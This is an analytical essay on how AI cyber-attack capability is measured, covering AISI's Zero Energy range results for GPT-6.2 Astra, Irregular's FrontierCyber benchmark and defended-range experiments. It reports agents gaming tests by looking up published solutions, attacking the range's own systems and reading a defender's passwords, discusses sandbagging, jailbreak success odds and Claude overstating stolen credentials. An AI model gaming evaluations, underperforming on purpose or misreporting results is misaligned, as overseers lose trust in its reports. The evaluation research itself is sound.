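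AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But both Astra models solved it in every completed run, so AISI can compare them only on time and cost. Even a more capable model could not score higher than 12 out of 12. The results put the Astra models above GPT-5.6 Sol but give little idea of the size of the gap, and AISI cannot say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

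### Research during the attack

The Astra models treated the network as an open research problem. AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, says they formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking and designed experiments to test them. They combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography, the internal workings of operating systems, and communication protocols.

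AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. The change of range may explain part of it, because known methods would work on The Last Ones, so a model there had less reason to do original research. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better comparison than those earlier runs because it faced the same new network. It failed, so the design of the range is unlikely to explain everything.

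The models also can't have remembered the answer. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as writing, "It was solved the first time we used it." Unlike MHBench's Equifax replica, the test had no earlier attempts or published solutions that could have been in the training data.

### What the router fault changed

AISI says readers should treat its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the scaffold and token budget, because improving either could only have helped the models. But one mistake made the range easier than AISI intended, so the models might have done worse on the network it meant to build.

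The agents were meant to start outside the company's protected network and first break into its externally reachable hosts. But a misconfigured router let them reach internal services and domain controllers, the servers that run Active Directory, from their starting machine. They still had no login credentials. AISI says they in effect started from a position of assumed compromise, so the runs didn't properly test the first break-in.

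This can matter for lateral movement even though many tests of it deliberately start inside the network. The intruder at the battery company had to take over other machines because his first one couldn't reach the research subnet. An agent that can contact domain controllers from its own machine may be able to skip some of those moves.

The runs are strong evidence that the Astra models can take control of a carefully configured Windows domain. Because of the fault, they are weaker evidence that the models can move from host to host through a network whose barriers are all in place. In one respect the agents had a harder start than the intruder at the battery company, because he already had an employee's password and they had to obtain their first credential themselves.

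The fault was arguably a fair part of the test. Nobody planted it and AISI's own review missed it, but the agents found it and noticed that they could use it. Real administrators misconfigure routers too, and a range without a planted route is supposed to show whether a model can find such mistakes.

I think this argument is right about the models' skill, but it doesn't make this a valid test of the network's design. Nobody knows whether the agents would have got in, or how many more hosts they would have needed, if the router had worked as intended. Starting conditions can decide such results. Constantin reports that in Booz Allen's ranking, Claude Mythos was the only model that took over the domain without a stolen credential.

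The fault also makes AISI's failed prediction less striking, because the institute was predicting how models would do on the range it thought it had built. The fault matters much less for the comparison between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed. Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen network isolation in the next version.

### Which other conditions matter

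AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, because they didn't work well with nested virtualisation (running one virtual machine inside another). Credential Guard keeps some login secrets in a separate part of a computer's memory, so that an intruder who controls the machine can't simply read them. Stolen credentials are one of the main ways to get from one host to the next, so turning these protections off may have made some lateral movement much easier.

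How much turning off Credential Guard helped the agents depends on where they got their credentials. Credential Guard doesn't protect every kind of secret, and it can't help if someone has left a password in a readable file. It also doesn't protect the account database on a domain controller, so turning it off probably mattered more on the way to the research domain than at the last step. AISI could measure the effect by running the same models on the range with Credential Guard on, if it can find hardware that supports it.

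The range's machines had only security updates from before September 2026, so they were at least two months behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that installed updates promptly might have closed some of the routes. This weakens the claim that the models can defeat a fully updated network, but it affects the evidence on lateral movement only if the agents used flaws that the missing updates fixed.

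Even then, outdated software probably helped the models less than it would help a human attacker. A human can look up flaws published since the network was last updated, but these agents had no internet access. OpenAI had assessed GPT-6 Astra by 1 September, so the model's training data is very unlikely to have described flaws that software makers announced later. If the model used any of those flaws, it had probably found them itself.

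Disabling the safeguards doesn't weaken the finding on lateral movement, but it leaves open how easily a member of the public could get the same help. OpenAI reports that, in tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Someone who tried ten different approaches, each with an 8.5% chance of working, would get at least one past the safeguards about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). But an attack that lasts many hours would require the model to keep complying after the first answer, and OpenAI could notice the activity and block the account. Thesis9 adds that OpenAI tightened its safeguards for higher-risk requests when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users.

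The narrow goal matters little, because an agent that recovers one password hash has reached a well-protected part of the network, and a test of movement needs little more than that, even if the agent hasn't stolen research or shut down a factory. The lack of defenders who could respond is a larger limitation, because an agent that nobody interrupts can experiment until its budget runs out.

### Real products with no planted flaws

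Irregular also had to score models without a known solution when it built FrontierCyber, a benchmark that tests them on real software and hardware. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* lists phones, databases, hosted services and live networks among the targets. The model gets a starting point and a security goal, such as reading data it isn't authorized to see. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look.

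Before any model attempts a challenge, Irregular rates its expected difficulty as Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. The rating depends on how many steps an attack would probably take, how strong the defences are, and how much of the code the model can see. It also depends on how closely other researchers have examined the product and how often they have found flaws in it. A product that thousands of experts have searched for years is likely to be harder than one that nobody has studied.

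Irregular then checks its predictions against what the models do, which should improve later predictions. But if Irregular moved a challenge from Hard to Medium because several models had solved it, the bands would partly describe past results and be less useful as an independent measure of how hard the challenges are.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
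|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

GPT-6 Astra clearly improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, solving about two and a half times as many challenges. The difficulty bands look much less reliable, because success should fall with each harder band if they measure difficulty for models well. Instead, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium.

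Some of this could be chance, and Irregular doesn't say how many challenges are in each band. Another possible reason is that the ratings are based on what a security engineer would find difficult, and a long, tedious program may put off a human researcher but cause a model little trouble. An evaluator shouldn't read much into success at one Hard challenge, and Help Net Security says Irregular judges capability across the whole set.

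### Giving credit for unfinished attacks

Without a planted route, evaluators have no list of steps for measuring partial progress. Irregular instead plants markers, such as unusual strings, files and database entries, in places the model shouldn't be able to see. The markers serve only to show that the model has got past a barrier, and they don't help it break in.

For example, a web browser on a phone shouldn't be able to find out which other apps are installed. Irregular puts an app with a unique name on the phone. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has very probably got past the browser's restrictions, even if it never completes the attack. Automated checks and human experts then assess how far it got, with help from an AI grader that compares transcripts with examples the experts have marked.

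An evaluator could use this idea to measure lateral movement on a range like Zero Energy by putting a uniquely named file on every host, readable only by someone who controls that host. Each file name in the transcript would show that the agent had taken over another machine, whatever route it took. The files would distinguish an agent that never left its starting machine from one that stopped just short of the research domain, although both would score zero on the final goal.

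She would still have to judge whether each captured host brought the agent closer to the goal. After the first successful run, she could trace the route and use it to score later attempts. But a later agent might find a different route, and scoring it against the first one would miss its progress. Markers on every host avoid that problem, so she would do best to use them along with the traced route.

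### Keeping the comparison fair

Real products change with each update, and a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September. The same challenge would then test the model's knowledge of a published flaw instead of its ability to discover an unknown one. Irregular therefore keeps a fixed snapshot of each evaluation, including the software versions, goals and scoring rules. It compared GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot.

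A test can use real products and still be unrealistic. Help Net Security says that each FrontierCyber target keeps its real defences. But Irregular reports disabling a browser's content sandbox, a barrier around the code that websites run, for a challenge in which GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw. The flaw alone wouldn't let an attacker take over the browser in its usual configuration. As with Credential Guard on Zero Energy, readers need to know what the evaluators switched off to interpret a success.

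FrontierCyber also provides mostly indirect evidence about lateral movement. The three discoveries that Irregular describes involve a database system, a browser and a phone. A new flaw in a widely used database could help an attacker take over the next host, but finding it doesn't show that the model could choose that host or take the right steps after reaching it.

In Irregular's other tests, the average success rate on short, well-defined network attack tasks rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. On the longer scenarios in CyScenarioBench, it rose from 27% to 59%. AISI's results on Zero Energy went from no successes to success in every completed run. The three tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the pattern is what one would expect if small gains in reliability at each step compound over a 32-step attack. Irregular found almost no improvement in avoiding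 detection, at 51% for the older model and 52% for the newer one.

### Was the target hardened?

AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, particularly the condition that a model can carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal. Irregular is more cautious about GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model could threaten real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

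Both can be right, because the tests had different targets. Irregular's were mostly individual products, some of which experts have spent years trying to break. AISI's was a company network, where an attacker can look for one weak connection among many machines. A network of well-made products can still be vulnerable if someone has set one up badly.

Zero Energy was more hardened than The Last Ones and probably better protected than many companies. But its router was misconfigured, its updates were old, Credential Guard, an important Windows protection, was off, and nobody could respond to an alarm. The result makes OpenAI's rating more plausible, and a cautious developer has good reason to act on it. To show that the models meet the condition without qualification, AISI would need to repeat the success with the router fixed and Credential Guard on.

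## What do ranges leave out, and does it matter?

Even with its router fixed and Credential Guard on, Zero Energy would have no security team, no employees, no cloud services and hardly any old equipment. Most ranges lack the same things. Some of these gaps make a range easier to take over than a real company's network, and others make it harder, so the same score can overstate the danger to one company and understate it for another.

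### Nobody answers the alarm

In July 2026 AISI wrote that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy does have endpoint protection, but Help Net Security notes that it has no security operations centre (the team that watches a company's alerts) and no person or AI agent to respond to an intrusion.

These gaps make a range easier to attack than a well-run company's network. A company's defenders can disconnect a captured host or change a stolen password, and the agent then has to regain the access it lost. Mistakes also matter more, because they can alert someone who ends the attack. The agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps finishes about 92% of the time if it can retry each failed step once. If each failed first attempt has a one-in-four chance of alerting someone who ends the attack, that falls to about 63% ((0.95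 + 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.95)^32). If the chance of an alert is one in two, it falls to about 43%.

Persistence therefore helps a model more on an undefended range than it would against a monitored company. This difference may matter more with newer models. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at long attacks but hardly any better at avoiding detection.

An evaluator can measure part of this effect without adding a defender. If the range has ordinary monitoring, she can check the logs after each run and report how far the agent got before it set off the first serious alert. She would still have to guess how quickly a real team would have responded.

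### Opus 4.6 against itself

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tests how a defender affects an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two professional training networks while another Opus 4.6 agent defended them. The attacker had already taken over both networks when they had no defender. The first network represents a technology company, and the attacker found 13 hosts on it. The second represents a healthcare provider and a government agency. It has about 15 hosts, and each organisation has its own Active Directory forest.

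The defender had a large advantage. It started 30 minutes before the attacker, with a plan of the network, administrator passwords for every host and access to the monitoring systems. The attacker had only its own machine and the addresses of the outermost hosts. The researchers then repeated both tests with a smaller defending model, alias2-mini, which is meant to run on an organisation's own computers. These are all the sessions they list:

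| Network | Defender | Duration | Hosts taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Two organisations | None | 11 h 24 min | 8 of 15 |
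| Two organisations | None | 10 h 5 min | 3 of 15 |
| Two organisations | None | 22 h 18 min | 16 (one beyond the planned 15) |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

At the technology company, the Opus defender changed every password in the domain and blocked thousands of login attempts, but it left the default password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found one of the new passwords in the record of the defender's commands, and took over the domain.

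The researchers report this as a fall from 11 hosts to 6 and a threefold increase in time. The fall in hosts is weak evidence because it compares the defended run with the undefended run that reached more hosts. The other undefended run also ended at six, after some workstations crashed. The increase in time is more convincing, since both undefended runs took less than half as long as the defended one. The defender delayed the attacker's control of the domain, the strictest measure, but did not prevent it.

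Slowing an attack down may still help a defender by making the agent less effective. In sessions of more than eight hours, the scaffold had to shorten its record of earlier work, and the agent sometimes lost credentials it had found and had to search for them again.

On the second network, the Opus defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in. The comparison with the undefended run is uneven, because the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take that whole network, and the researchers stopped the defended run after seven hours. Even so, the attacker took three hosts in the first four hours without a defender and none with one.

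The run with alias2-mini makes that zero harder to interpret. This defender put its firewall rules on its own machine, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attacker, yet the attacker still took over nothing. The researchers credit strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, both already in place before either agent started. The same protections hadn't stopped the attacker in the undefended sessions, so luck may partly explain both results.

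The researchers ran each combination of network and defender only once. By the Wilson interval, one failure in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate as high as 79%. The attacker was also noisy, although it was instructed to be stealthy. The researchers say this probably makes the defenders look better at detection than they would be against a careful intruder.

These runs show that a defender can make a large difference and that a badly prepared one may make none. They don't justify reducing every score from an undefended range by the same proportion, such as half.

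The study also argues that ranges with AI defenders will stay useful for longer, because better models will improve the defence as well as the attack. That would keep scores away from 100% but make progress harder to see. If attackers and defenders improved equally, the success rate might not change. An evaluator who wants to track attackers from year to year should keep one defender fixed and test newer ones separately.

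### RAND's case for active defenders

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) also calls for tests with active defenders, though its own experiment had none. RAND, the American research organisation where the researchers work, had earlier given capture-the-flag challenges to people using chatbots from August 2025. The participants had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

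The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its operators used prompts with no real cyber expertise and did little besides handle processes that had stopped responding.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests against passive targets are becoming too easy to be informative. They also point out that such tests leave out the help AI gives defenders. But a range with defenders costs more to build, and its results depend on how good the defenders are. If one institute hires an excellent team and another uses a weak program, their scores for the same model won't be comparable.

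### No staff and no noise

A range without employees is harder to attack in one respect, because the agent has nobody to trick. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that most successful attacks still exploit known flaws, weak credentials or social engineering (tricking people). Like a staging copy, a range also lacks most of the credentials and documents that people leave behind at work. Builders can plant a few, but people in a real office create new ones every day.

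Having no employees also makes a range easier to attack, because nobody can report a strange login or an oddly behaving laptop to the IT department. For an agent that starts with a foothold, this advantage may outweigh the lost chance to deceive people.

Background traffic matters mainly when there is a defender. Suppose a company records 200,000 logins a day and its alarm wrongly flags one in 10,000. That makes 20 false alarms a day, so if an intruder sets off five more, the security team has 25 to investigate. On a range with no background traffic, all the alarms come from the intruder, which makes detection too easy.

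It also lets the defender block traffic without penalty. In the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tests on two MHBench networks, Opus 4.6 took all 6 flags on the smaller network and 20 of 30 on the larger one when nobody was defending them. A single defending agent with full access to every host reduced both totals to zero, for less than $3 per session. But on the larger network it did so by blocking traffic until every server was unreachable, which would have stopped everyone from working in a real company.

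A fairer test would require the defender to keep the company running. The builders could add programs that log in, open files and send email as employees would, then deduct points from the defender whenever a program can't finish its work.

### Small, tidy and on site

The effect of having few hosts depends on whether the builders planted a route through the network. If they did, the route exists whatever the network's size, so a model has less to search when there are fewer hosts. Kimi-K3's better results on the smaller RangeBench networks suggest this.

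Without a planted route, a small network can be harder to attack than a large one because it contains fewer mistakes. Suppose one host in 200 has a weakness an agent could use to continue its attack. A network of 20 hosts has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such host (1 − 0.995^20), while a network of 1,000 has a chance of more than 99%. Zero Energy's small size may therefore have made it harder to attack than a large company with equally careful administrators.

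Old equipment and forgotten accounts usually help an attacker too. When Opus 4.6 attacked the undefended technology company network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, it exploited no software flaws and relied entirely on default or reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools. On the other network, one shared administrator password gave access to six more hosts. A newly built range has weaknesses like these only if its builders add them.

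Earlier break-ins can leave openings as well. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by building on another model's earlier work on the same target. A company that never fully cleaned up after an intrusion might give an agent the same advantage. Clutter can also waste an agent's time with false leads and machines that don't work as expected, but on balance a tidy range is probably harder to move through than a neglected company's network.

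Cloud identity services change what an attacker needs to do. Many companies pay an outside provider to check logins for their email, payroll and other services. An intruder who steals an employee's login session may be able to read her email from anywhere, without taking over another host. But the provider may ask for a second proof of identity or notice a login from an unusual place.

AISI acknowledged that a fully on-site network like Zero Energy is unusual today, according to Help Net Security. Adding cloud identity might make the range easier or harder, but it would test some different skills, so success on Zero Energy is weaker evidence about companies that keep most of their accounts in the cloud. Evaluators can't easily add it, because a provider's login service runs on the provider's own servers and a sealed range can't connect to them. AISI's search of its own cloud platform, which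 it could authorize itself, covers part of what the ranges miss.

### When the model recognises a range

A model may detect that it is in a range from clues such as new machines, nearly empty mailboxes, and an unknown company. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness, and it can make a score too high or too low.

A model that recognises it is being tested for dangerous abilities might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would then understate what it can do, and its developer might release it with too few restrictions. AISI evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

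Recognizing that a range is a test could also raise a model's score, because the model might agree to attack an obviously fictional company but refuse to attack a real one. This matters less when evaluators have disabled the safeguards to measure ability, and more when they want to know what the public version would do for a criminal.

Anthropic's tests after the PyPI incident come closest to measuring how recognising a range affects a model's behaviour. They suggest that the effect varies by model, since the newer models might have behaved better on a real network, while Mythos 5 hardly responded to signs that the systems were real. But the tests measured harmful actions, so they don't show whether recognising a range changes how many hosts a model can take over.

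A model can also attack the test itself, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* gives several examples. On a commercial training network, an Opus 4.6 agent captured 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers could verify only 14 because the agent had looked up published solutions. Counting all 19 would have inflated the score by more than a third. Other agents attacked the systems that ran the range when they could not reach their targets. In one test, the attacker found the defender's instructions, including administrator passwords, on a machine the two shared.

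These shortcuts wouldn't exist on a company's network, so a score that includes them overstates the model's ability. The researchers responded by giving the attacker and defender separate machines and telling the agents which systems were out of bounds. Taking the shortcuts doesn't prove that the agents knew they were in a test, since real intruders also take any shortcut they find.

An evaluator could measure awareness more directly by building two versions of the same range, one with obvious signs of being artificial and the other with a convincing company history and years of files. With ten runs on each, only a gap of about six successes would be clearly larger than chance, so detecting a small effect would take many more runs.

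### Ranges that outsiders cannot check

Evaluators keep ranges private partly because an agent can find published solutions, as this one did. A detailed description of a successful attack could also help criminals train their own agents or practise against a realistic company.

When a range is kept secret, outsiders have to trust the evaluator's account of how hard it is and what went wrong. Readers know about Zero Energy's misconfigured router because AISI disclosed it. If AISI had missed the fault or decided not to mention it, nobody outside could have found it by running the range themselves. The two training networks in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* are also private, so outsiders can't repeat the runs to see whether the defender or luck explains the result. Some of the study's researchers work for the company that supplies the networks.

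Commercial platforms pose another problem because their owners can withdraw them. The study notes that Hack The Box, which runs online hacking exercises, closed a service that earlier researchers had used to test attacking and defending agents, so nobody can now reproduce those results.

Evaluators could reduce the problem by letting a second institute run the range under a confidentiality agreement, or by publishing the range once it is too easy to be useful. AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can test a model together. But a second institute also needs access to the model, preferably with its safeguards off. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers their latest models until testing in the United States was complete.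 The British AI minister said his government had since worked with the White House to keep AISI's early access.

### Do range scores predict real intrusions?

The best-known account of an AI agent moving through real networks for an attacker comes from Anthropic. In November 2025 the company reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding flaws, collecting credentials and using them to get further into networks. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions.

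Range results from that period would not have suggested that a model could do this alone, since none of the models AISI tested up to February 2026 could finish The Last Ones. But GTG-1002's model wasn't working alone, and a person who corrects an agent a few times can prevent the kind of early mistake that ends a run on a range. The targets may also have been less well protected in places. A low score for an unassisted model is therefore poor evidence that skilled criminals can't use it. Zero Energy has the same limitation, because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

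The account also describes a weakness that ranges do catch. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check these claims by hand, whereas on a range, a program that checks for the flag would reject them.

Security researchers questioned the report because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the addresses and other traces that would let defenders look for the same intruder. Outsiders therefore couldn't verify the intrusions or the model's share of the work. It is also unclear what the 80% to 90% is a percentage of. If it's a share of actions, a model could reach it by running thousands of scans while people made every important decision. Anthropic also corrected its first description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests,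 often several per second. Its account is good evidence that attackers tried this and at least some evidence that it worked, but it can't be used to calibrate a range.

Later reports are even less detailed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took down some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. "AI-assisted" could mean that an agent crossed the network by itself or that someone used a chatbot to write an email. The accidental break-ins by models under test in 2026 are better documented, but the targets were whichever systems an agent happened to reach, so they don't show how often an agent would succeed against companies in general.

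The NCSC is cautious about what a range can show, including in the December result. Besides warning that the models had not faced a capable security team, Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different organisations. AISI never tested the models against the good monitoring and on-call team that some companies have, while a company with old servers, shared passwords and nobody watching at night may be an easier target than the range.

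According to Mathur, AISI says an attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any security team. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, an attack that started at 6 p.m. on Friday would finish before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday, and a team that works office hours would find out on Monday. The Opus defender noticed its attacker within about two hours on one network and half an hour on the other, which would leave someone on duty plenty of time to interrupt such an attack.

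Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's to become available during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. But AISI warned in July that the gap it measured does not predict whether open models will match the recent large jumps by closed ones. Haigh's date is therefore an extrapolation, though companies can act on it without knowing whether it is exact. His advice includes fixing flaws within hours, protecting administrator accounts and taking offline any old systems that companies can't update or monitor.
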